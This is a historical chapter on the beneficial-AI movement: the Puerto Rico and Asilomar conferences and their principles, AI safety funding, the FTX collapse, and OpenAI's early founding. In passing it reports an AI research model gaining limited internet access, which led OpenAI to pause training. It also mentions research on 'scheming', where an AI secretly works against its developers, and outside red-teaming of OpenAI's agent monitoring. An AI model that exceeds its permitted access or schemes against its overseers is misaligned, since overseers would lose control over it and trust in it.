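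## The Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences on beneficial AI

The conference that finally convinced Karnofsky in early 2015 was the Future of Life Institute's first large event. Tegmark, Tallinn, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna had founded the institute in March 2014, and volunteers did all its work. Many AI researchers avoided the subject of superintelligence at the time. Scott Alexander, in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) on his blog Slate Star Codex, retells a story about a postdoc who hid his AI safety research from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. Within three years of its founding, the institute had gotten leading AI researchers to sign public statements on the subject.

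### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The guests met in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific organising committee included Stuart Russell, his textbook co-author Peter Norvig of Google, and all three founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought the year before. It also included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell, who had together led a panel on the long-term future of AI for the field's main professional society in 2008 and 2009. Invited AI researchers could see that respected colleagues were behind the conference.

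The guests also included economists, lawyers and philosophers, along with Elon Musk and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. Most of the programme would have suited an ordinary technology conference. It covered the effect of AI on jobs, the law on self-driving cars, and how and when people might build human-level AI. Late on Sunday afternoon, the guests discussed the "intelligence explosion", in which a machine improves its own design, uses the better design to improve itself further, and soon far surpasses human ability.

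The open letter came out on 11 January. CSER, the Cambridge centre that helped organise the conference, reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that the first signatories included over 70 scientists and safety researchers. The number of signatories later passed 11,000.

The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), starts from the field's success. AI methods were moving from the laboratory into profitable use, so even small improvements were worth large sums and attracted more investment. The signatories recommended research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They listed the end of disease and poverty among the possible benefits and did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

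Yudkowsky and Bostrom could sign this, as could Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known researchers in deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. These three researchers' signatures are good evidence that they considered such research respectable, but weak evidence that they feared losing control of AI.

A longer document accompanied the letter and gave examples of useful research, some of it in economics, law and ethics. The Future of Life Institute divides the technical research into verification, validity, security and control. For a self-driving car, verification means checking that the software obeys its specification, and validity means checking that the specification describes what people want from the car. Security means keeping attackers out, and control means that a person can correct or stop the car if something still goes wrong. All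 four problems also arise for a superintelligence, where mistakes would be much harder to undo.

### Musk's $10 million

On 15 January, within days of the letter, Musk promised the institute $10 million for research. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics.

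Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) describes some of the winners. Three projects would develop ways for AI systems to learn people's preferences by observing their behaviour. Tom Dietterich, president of the field's main professional society, would study how a system can recognise situations its designers never anticipated and act cautiously in them. A MIRI researcher received money to work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports grants of $1.5 million for a policy research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge and $136,000 for a study of human control over AI weapons.

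Musk's share of this round was $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The extra money also solved an accounting problem. Musk's gift had to pay out exactly $2 million a year for three years, so any one- or two-year project would have left some of the later money unspent. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, helped review the applications.

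Open Philanthropy called this the first set of grants meant to bring mainstream academics into the subject. It was pleased with the result but also published some reservations. The institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought the small budgets might be one reason, and that the withdrawals might partly explain why the winners did relatively little work on deep learning. In hindsight this was a serious gap, since today's most capable systems all rely on deep learning.

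### Why "beneficial"

The organisers' statements suggest they preferred "beneficial" to "safe" for two reasons. The word covered more subjects, so an economist who studied unemployment could work on beneficial AI without having a view on superintelligence. It also let AI researchers join without conceding that their life's work was dangerous. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Tegmark compared safety research to the fire extinguishers and fire codes that people developed after learning to make fire. Tallinn compared advanced AI to a rocket, which needs steering once it picks up speed.

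Both comparisons assume that the technology will go ahead. Tegmark told a reporter that there was a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it (Carrier Management, 2015). People could win such a race by speeding up the wisdom or slowing down the power, and the institute proposed only the first. Russell and Tegmark even argued that safety research would help AI progress continue, because without it a few local failures could reduce public confidence in AI and slow research down.

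This was probably a good tactic. A call to slow down would have asked researchers to act against their careers and employers, and many influential people would have refused to sign.

### Asilomar, January 2017

The second conference took place from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on limits for genetic engineering. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists attendees including Musk, Larry Page, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, the AI laboratory founded in late 2015. Effective altruists including MacAskill and Karnofsky also attended, and Open Philanthropy was one of the sponsors. Some attendees, such as Andrew Ng, were sceptical of the whole subject.

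On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander described the programme as a successful effort to make the subject normal. Researchers could tell their friends they were going to hear about jobs and biased algorithms, then spend an afternoon in the middle of the conference on superintelligence. They heard prestigious people call for an end to the taboo and saw the audience applaud. Alexander thought this persuaded everyone that everyone else agreed, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

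The organisers also wanted a written set of principles. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they collected proposals from existing reports on AI, merged those that overlapped, and sent the list to the attendees for comment before the conference. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list over lunch and sometimes produced several versions of one principle. The organisers then polled all the attendees on every version and kept only those that at least 90 percent supported, which left 23 principles. About 1,800 AI and robotics researchers and 3,900 other people have since signed them.

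Requiring 90 percent agreement favours general wording. In a group of 100, eleven objectors can remove a principle, and the easiest way to win their support is to delete whatever they object to. Even so, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains some definite expectations about the future.

- **Race avoidance** asks developers to "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". This matters only if several teams are close to the front at the same time. If the first to finish gains a great advantage, each team has a reason to skip tests, even if all of them would prefer that everyone tested.
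- **Shared prosperity** asks that the wealth AI creates be "shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". The authors expected AI to create a great deal of wealth and did not expect markets alone to spread it. Most of the economists at the conference believed that machines were already putting people out of work.
- **Capability caution** warns against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Read literally, this takes no side on whether superintelligence is coming. It does rule out planning as though it were impossible.
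- **Recursive self-improvement** demands "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could quickly get out of hand. Here the authors took the intelligence explosion seriously enough to want rules for it, though they did not propose to forbid such systems.
- **Common good** reserves superintelligence for "the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". The fear is that people might control a superintelligence perfectly well and use it for themselves.

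Even signatories disagreed about the capability caution principle. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted it because he thought scientists should not make unjustified assumptions. But he also thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and that this distracted from job losses and from terrorists who might misuse AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wanted to go further. He argued that people in AI safety should assume that AI will become as capable as possible, just as cryptographers plan for the worst case.

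### The "Luddite" award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives an annual "Luddite" award for opposition to technology. In December 2015, it nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, alongside campaigners against autonomous weapons and states that had banned red-light cameras (ITIF, 2015). The alarmists won in January with 27 percent of the public vote. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, argued that talk of doomsday frightens politicians and the public, who then support less research into a technology that could raise wages and productivity. He conceded in the announcement that Musk and Stephen Hawking, the two most famous targets, were not Luddites (ITIF, 2016).

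Russell and Tegmark (2015) had already replied to the nomination in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They pointed out that thousands of AI researchers supported the agenda and that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had raised the same concern. Their goal was "not to slow down AI research" but to ensure it could continue. They noted that investment in AI had reached record levels while the debate about its dangers grew. They also argued that biology and chemistry had flourished after governments banned biological and chemical weapons.

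The reply was right about the facts in 2015. Neither the letter nor the grants programme included a call to slow down, and investors were not scared off. But later events gave more support to Atkinson's broader worry that fear of catastrophe would feed efforts to hold AI back. In 2023 the institute itself called for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems.

### A movement of cosmologists?

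In New Left Review, Leonardo Impett's argument about the movement's origins is partly about expertise. He thinks that cosmologists are used to asking only what the laws of physics allow, and so overlook the practical difficulty of building anything. Tegmark argues that because any computer can in principle run any computation, an intelligent machine would need only an internet connection, not a body. Impett replies that this conclusion does not follow. Many AI researchers doubted that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching it.

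He is right about where the campaign began. Two of the institute's five founders are cosmologists, and its early money came mostly from Tallinn and Musk. But AI researchers did more than endorse the campaign. They filled most of the places on the Puerto Rico committee, and Horvitz and Selman had been studying long-term risks years before the institute existed. On the technical point, systems trained largely on text have since learned far more than Impett's sceptics expected, including olympiad-level mathematics. This suggests that the engineers' judgement of what was practical was no more reliable than Tegmark's judgement of what was possible, though it does not prove him right about superintelligence.

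### Principles that bind nobody

Alexander called most of the Asilomar principles "generic platitudes", and found it funny to watch brilliant people debate them. People at some tables rolled their eyes, while those at others nearly came to blows. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the principles, made more specific complaints in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017). Under one principle, efforts against catastrophic risks must be "commensurate with their expected impact". Lin objected that this runs into the problem of very small probabilities, which Greaves and MacAskill later faced too. He also doubted that AI developers could enforce a professional code, because anyone who can write code may build AI, whereas doctors and architects need training and a licence.

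Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had signed the 2015 letter, worried about who would interpret the principles. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, he cited the principle that AI should respect the processes on which a healthy society depends. He argued that people disagree about what a healthy society is, and that unless companies disclose what their systems are for and how they work, the public must trust "technology elites" to settle such questions fairly.

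Lin defended norms as much better than nothing, though a poor main safeguard. Shared principles can give employees, journalists and legislators a standard to hold a company to. In 2023 the text appeared in a California Legislature resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, but resolutions of this kind create no legal duties.

### Two principles in late 2026

Hassabis signed the principles, as did Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who both worked at OpenAI at the time. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic now compete to build the most capable systems, though their researchers cooperate on some safety questions. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic staff helped to write *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical study by van der Weij and colleagues of why traits spread during training. But the race avoidance principle was about safety standards, where the record is worse.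 When outside researchers began testing OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, according to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* by the evaluation group METR. OpenAI now monitors these runs for its most capable models. The principle was meant to prevent this kind of omission, although the omission does not prove that competition caused it.

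Whether companies have kept to the principle on recursive self-improvement depends on what counts as a self-improving system. In the Future of Life Institute's *Where are the safety teams?* (2025), a staff member warned that companies were racing to build such models and were selling "the lack of human supervision". In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. It also said it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The following month, however, its chief Koray Kavukcuoglu told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

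OpenAI's controls could fairly be called strict. It paused training of its most capable models for eleven days in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI chose these measures itself after the incident, and the Asilomar principles give nobody else the authority to decide whether those measures are enough.

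## The donors who paid for AI safety research, and the collapse of FTX

Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute paid for three years of grants. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Open Philanthropy, then provided most of the money that turned AI safety into a field with its own laboratories and training programmes. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated global spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

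### Open Philanthropy's spending

Open Philanthropy began its AI safety work in 2015 without a clear idea of what to fund. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, quote their colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who still could not tell in 2020 whether tighter regulation would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Strict rules might, for example, give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy therefore paid for academic research, policy institutes and training, and let its grantees choose their own approaches. It gave OpenAI $30 million. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, also list $14 million for MIRI, which Karnofsky had twice declined to recommend under its old name.

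Spending grew slowly at first. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis from 2022, found that the annual total had risen by about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021. If that trend had continued, the total would have reached $105 million in 2025. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected $70 million. Actual spending in 2025 was more than three times the $105 million projection.

The totals depend on what they include. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* covers research on risks from advanced AI and relies on Open Philanthropy's public grants database. The database omits some large grants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to donors by an organisation that makes grants itself. The totals in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) also include security and "fieldbuilding", which means training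 people and starting organisations.

| Year | Public database | Coefficient Giving's own total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46 million | – |
| 2024 | $63.6 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $324.3 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | $240.6 million by 1 November | over $1 billion expected |

The database figures for 2025 and 2026 cover Coefficient's whole fund for AI work, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier figures, and the right-hand column is the better guide to growth. In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

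Coefficient Giving sped up its spending mainly because its leaders now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had worked on global health and was at first sceptical that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he writes that people who expected AGI soon had predicted recent progress much better than he had. Better AI systems had also made safety experiments easier to run. Coefficient's spending on technical research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

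Coefficient now makes decisions faster too. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigates it. Twelve days after first talking to Coefficient, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

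### The other donors

Jaan Tallinn has long been the field's second major donor. He gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which asks a panel of part-time advisers to recommend grants. Manifund puts SFF's totals at $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. About $29 million of the 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Tallinn's priorities include speed limits, off-switches and other ways to restrict AI. In 2026 he shared the main round with another donor for the first time, when Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million.

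Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made the largest single gift, at least on paper. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency started as a joke. They were worth about $665 million at market prices, but nobody could sell that many without driving the price down. A reader of *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* guessed that the institute might get half the paper value. The institute has spent the money slowly. It made perhaps $5 million in grants in 2024, some of it for doctoral students and postdocs. The gift made the institute one of the few large organisations in the field that did not need Open Philanthropy's money.

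Manifund's best guesses of what the field's main donors gave in 2025 add up to about $566 million, of which $409 million, or 72 percent, came from Coefficient. (This includes money from a second Coefficient fund, so it is higher than the totals above.) For 2026, the expected total is about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient's share is 54 percent. The largest new donor is the OpenAI Foundation, at $250 million, though it had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Manifund warns that some money is counted twice, when one fund gives through another. The list also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

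Coefficient Giving sees this dependence as a problem. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) concedes that a donor with such a large share has blind spots. For example, Open Philanthropy was slow to notice that more capable AI had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and a smaller fund noticed first. Many grantees also want most of their money to come from other donors. This is especially true of policy groups, because people judge them by who funds them. The same post compares the field with climate philanthropy, which received $9–15 billion in 2023, about twenty times what donors gave to AI safety and security in 2024.

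The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly than the money. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated that it had about 400 people in 2022. In 2025 he counted about 1,100, of whom roughly 600 did technical research. Many newcomers pass through MATS, a training programme that some Stanford students started as a side project. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, and the first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and accepts 4 to 7 percent of applicants. It reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

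### What holds the community together

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied these people as an "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. They traced how effective altruism, research on existential risk and AI safety came together, and examined four practices that keep the community going and spread its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

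The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, and finds forums where people debate the future of AI. Their arguments persuade her to take a job at a company that builds language models, and she reads the forums' papers in her spare time. Eventually she realises that the community that shaped her main decisions is also influencing companies, universities, journalists and governments. 80,000 Hours gives this kind of career advice, and LessWrong is the best-known of the forums.

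The other three practices build on these. Members use forecasts of when AGI will arrive to judge how urgent the work is and which projects could finish in time. Researchers turn the community's concerns into technical problems in papers, which members often discuss on the forums long before a journal or conference could publish them. Prizes attract people who would never apply for a job or a grant, but the donor chooses the question and usually the judges.

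Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left parallel communities, such as AI ethics, out of their analysis. Their study is therefore good evidence of how AI safety works, but it cannot show that the field is unusual. Economists also have their own career advice, forecasts, journals and prizes. One difference is that Open Philanthropy has paid for examples of all four in AI safety, so one donor's mistaken assumption could affect them all.

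### Three causes compared

Taillandier and colleagues, unlike Ahmed, compare effective altruists' work across tropical diseases, cultured meat (meat grown from animal cells) and AI safety, combining three research projects with more than 200 interviews. In all three areas, effective altruists came in as outsiders, made their own estimates of what mattered, and often trusted these over the rankings of established experts. Their relations with scientists differed greatly from one area to another.

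In tropical disease, effective altruists mostly paid to distribute cheap existing treatments, such as deworming pills and mosquito nets, rather than getting involved in the science. One interviewee called this "more like a supply line thing". They also used the word "neglected" more broadly than specialists, who speak of "neglected tropical diseases" to distinguish them from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS, which get more money. Effective altruists counted malaria as neglected too, because an extra dollar could still do so much good there.

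Cultured meat was a new industry with few products to evaluate. Effective altruists gave money to its nonprofits, founded companies and joined others. One interviewee guessed that effective altruists made up 20 to 40 percent of the people in the field. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, thought cultured meat might take 10 to 70 years to become competitive, and called its own calculation of one group's cost-effectiveness too speculative. Some scientists and founders were glad of the money but complained about amateurs who used "some little, tiny equation" to justify their spending.

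Karnofsky had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise in AI safety, so effective altruists funded the creation of one. Some researchers joined for moral reasons. A graduate student told Taillandier that the arguments about AI risk had seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning, but that thinking about the moral value of future people changed his mind. A computer science professor said he might work on AI safety if he were a better person, but that he would lose his funding and could not support as many students.

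AI safety depends more on its members' judgement than global health or cultured meat does. In 2012, Giving What We Can lowered its estimate for deworming after outside reviewers found serious errors in the figures it relied on. Cultured meat companies will learn from their sales whether people want the product. AI safety researchers can test today's systems, but they cannot observe the catastrophe they most want to prevent, or easily tell whether their work has made it less likely. Campos and Schiff also point to this lack of feedback in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Some interviewees also doubted the arithmetic. One, who gave mainly to malaria charities, called longtermists' expected values "kind of like magic numbers".

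### Is the field too insular?

Critics say that AI safety researchers mostly talk to, work with and take money from each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes people in San Francisco, Berkeley and London who share offices and houses with people at the companies they are supposed to watch, and have relationships with them. Its example is the evaluation group METR, whose founder and several researchers came from leading AI companies, while others came from Coefficient, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Such ties can create conflicts of interest, although the reporter's sources thought people generally handled them in good faith.

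The article also gives examples of how insularity might harm research. Many newcomers went into mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of AI models. Specialists in language processing complained that the newcomers ignored existing work and reinvented known methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and like-minded grantmakers. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with attempts some fifty years ago to teach apes language. They feared that scientists who hoped or expected to find something would again read too much into what they saw.

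Few alignment papers seem to have been independently checked. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. With a sample of only ten, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 percent, and Navaie judged all ten himself. He also didn't compare them with papers from the rest of machine learning, where independent replication may be nearly as rare. If it is, the problem would not come from AI safety's closed social world.

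Defenders reply that universities left researchers no choice. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Taillandier's professor and the postdoc who hid his safety research from his supervisor had the same problem. Universities also lack the computing power to train the largest models, and conferences take months to publish a result.

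This explains well how the field became separate, but it is a weaker defence of the field's habits now. Saphra calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students today. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Only the last reason has much to do with urgency, and none is about hostile professors. Researchers who want to join the Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, have to win the trust of existing members, even if they already work in alignment.

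The donors have paid for some disagreement. Open Philanthropy funded one study that found language models could help untrained people develop pathogens, and another that found little added risk of a biological attack. It also ran an essay contest on AI risk and, according to Berger and Oehlsen, gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its views. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which published the article on insularity. The charge of insularity is largely right about the field's social life and publishing, but there is still little evidence that insularity has led to wrong conclusions. In 2022, however, many people in the field trusted a donor they should have checked.

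### The Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried was a physics student when MacAskill told him about earning to give. He became a trader, gave away much of his salary, and in 2017 founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. Two years later he started FTX, an exchange where customers could buy, sell and store cryptocurrencies. By early 2022 he was worth more than $20 billion on paper and said he would give nearly all of it away. Effective altruists often named him as their best example of earning to give.

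In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to spend at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, on the long-term future that year. Nick Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run it, and MacAskill advised it without pay. The fund moved much faster than older foundations and gave selected people their own budgets for making grants. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that about $32 million went to AI safety between February and August. Ahmed and colleagues credit this money with helping to bring the community's ideas into the mainstream.

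The fund also offered large prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. In September it published its estimates, including a 15 percent chance that humanity would lose control of AGI with catastrophic results if AGI arrived by 2070. An argument that moved this figure below 3 percent or above 75 percent could win $1.5 million, though the fund's own staff would decide whether it had persuaded them. FTX collapsed seven weeks after the announcement, before the fund could pay the main prizes. Open Philanthropy held its smaller essay contest the following year.

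### The collapse of FTX

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth was a token that FTX had issued. The head of Binance, a rival exchange, then said he would sell his holdings of the token, and frightened customers withdrew billions of dollars from FTX within days. FTX could not pay them all, because Alameda had secretly taken about $8 billion of customers' deposits to cover its investments, loans and other spending. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

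A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

The bankruptcy also affected charities that had done nothing wrong. FTX's administrators could demand the return of gifts made shortly before the collapse, so grants received after 11 August 2022 were especially at risk. Some organisations had already spent the money, or had hired staff because they had been promised a grant. Effective Ventures, the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

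FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, and its administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The proceeds helped them promise most customers more than their accounts had been worth on the day of the bankruptcy. Many customers still lost out, because the coins they had held had since risen much further in value. Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued that these repayments meant his victims would lose nothing. Judge Kaplan answered that a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins does not deserve a lighter sentence.

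### The 51 percent bet

On his podcast in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying the one we have. Bankman-Fried said he would play, provided the second Earth was as valuable as the first. Cowen asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, until nothing was left. Bankman-Fried replied that he might end up with something enormously valuable instead.

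Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a player who looks only at expected value would never stop. After ten rounds the expected value is 1.02^10, or about 1.22 times the start. But the player must win all ten rounds to have anything left, and the chance of that is 0.51^10, or about one in 840. Winning all ten would leave 1,024 Earths. After a hundred rounds the expected value is more than seven times the start, but the chance of having anything left is about 6 in 10^30.

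Someone who bets this way is risk-neutral, and so values a sure thing and a gamble equally if they have the same expected value. Few people are risk-neutral about their own money, because a first million dollars changes a life much more than a second. Gamblers who want their wealth to grow over many rounds often follow the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to stake. On an even bet with a 51 percent chance of winning, the stake is 51 − 49 = 2 percent of the gambler's money. Ten losses in a row would then cost about 18 percent of it. The gambler is never ruined, but the expected gain over ten rounds is only 0.4 percent.

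Bankman-Fried said publicly that the Kelly criterion was too cautious for him because he planned to give his money away. Other effective altruists had made a milder version of this argument. If bed nets save one life for every $4,100, the second billion dollars saves about as many lives as the first, so a donor should care much less about risk than someone spending money on themselves.

The argument fails if each extra dollar does less good than the last, as effective altruists assume when they favour neglected problems. If the good a donor does grows with the square root of the money, doubling the money multiplies the good by only 1.41. The expected good from the bet is then 0.51 × 1.41 = 0.72 times the good the donor could do without betting. A sensible donor would refuse unless the chance of winning were above about 71 percent. This matters most for a donor as large as Bankman-Fried hoped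 to become, who would soon use up the best opportunities in a small field.

The bet also assumes that losing does no harm beyond the loss of the money. FTX's failure hurt its customers, its grantees and the causes it had supported. Even a risk-neutral donor should refuse the bet if losing does extra harm worth more than about 4 percent of the original stake (0.02 ÷ 0.49). A donor who gambles with other people's deposits and loses will do far more harm than that.

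### Did effective altruism license the fraud?

On the day of the bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote that if FTX had misused customers' money, he was furious, and that effective altruists should firmly reject the idea that good ends justify such means. He quoted passages from his book *What We Owe the Future*, published three months earlier, which warned against harmful acts that seem to have good consequences. The published record supports him, since "The Case for Strong Longtermism", his earlier paper with Greaves, had already made an exception for serious moral constraints, and theft obviously breaks one.

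Karnofsky had given a different warning in September 2022, in a post called *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He argued that people who try to maximise one thing will sacrifice everything else for it, and are very likely to be wrong about what to maximise. He thought the movement avoided disaster mostly because its members were moderate and did not fully follow its central idea. This is a less comfortable defence than MacAskill's because it relies on people's good sense to restrain the theory.

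Bankman-Fried had apparently considered the constraints and rejected them. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty to fraud, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted that view. She also said he would accept a coin flip that might destroy the world, as long as the other outcome made the world more than twice as good. Ellison hoped her testimony would earn her a lighter sentence, but her account of the coin flip closely matches what he had told Cowen. After the collapse, however, he told a Vox journalist that much of his talk about ethics had been a front.

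It is unclear whether Bankman-Fried ever calculated that the fraud was worth the risk. Kaplan thought he knew it was a crime and misjudged his chances of getting caught. In reflections published in 2024, MacAskill doubted that Bankman-Fried had made any careful calculation, and cited research by Eugene Soltes, who found that business criminals seldom weigh costs and benefits before they act. If MacAskill is right, the philosophy mattered less as a reason for the crime than as a source of confidence and a good reputation.

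Expected value reasoning recommends Bankman-Fried's imaginary bet if one accepts his assumptions, and the movement had no agreed answer to such cases, as the debate about very small probabilities shows. That doesn't mean effective altruism recommends stealing deposits. Nearly all of its leading writers had rejected that kind of act, and it was a terrible bet even without the moral objection. The movement is more open to criticism for how it treated him. Time magazine reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned several of the movement's leaders in 2018 and 2019 about his dishonesty and recklessness. Effective Ventures later hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. But even without knowing about it, the movement's leaders could have asked who supervised a man they were holding up as a model.

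### What the collapse changed

Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists on how the collapse of FTX had affected them. Their average satisfaction with the community fell by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale, and most remained satisfied. Trust suffered more than satisfaction, with about half saying the affair had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations or their leaders, and 31 percent saying they had lost substantial trust in its leaders and public figures. These surveys probably underestimate the damage, because people who had left in disgust were less likely to answer.

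The effect on funding is harder to measure. Jacco (2025) first reported in *Historical EA funding data* that grants across the movement had declined steadily since 2022, then withdrew the finding after readers supplied missing figures. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants while it decided how many of FTX's stranded grantees it could afford to help. Its later totals show that the loss to AI safety was brief, but the loss left researchers more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

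## OpenAI from its founding to the dismissal of Sam Altman

Most AI safety money before 2022 paid people to study the dangers of advanced AI, but Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI went to a group trying to build it. OpenAI's founders agreed with the beneficial AI movement that the technology could turn out very well or very badly, and they thought the safest course was for a charity to build it first. In November 2023, the charity's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

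### A charity to compete with Google

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. Google already owned DeepMind, and Musk wrote in early 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

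Altman first proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people decide how to use it for the good of the world whenever the answer was not obvious. He suggested Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. The panel was never formed. A later plan gave a nonprofit's board a veto over releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

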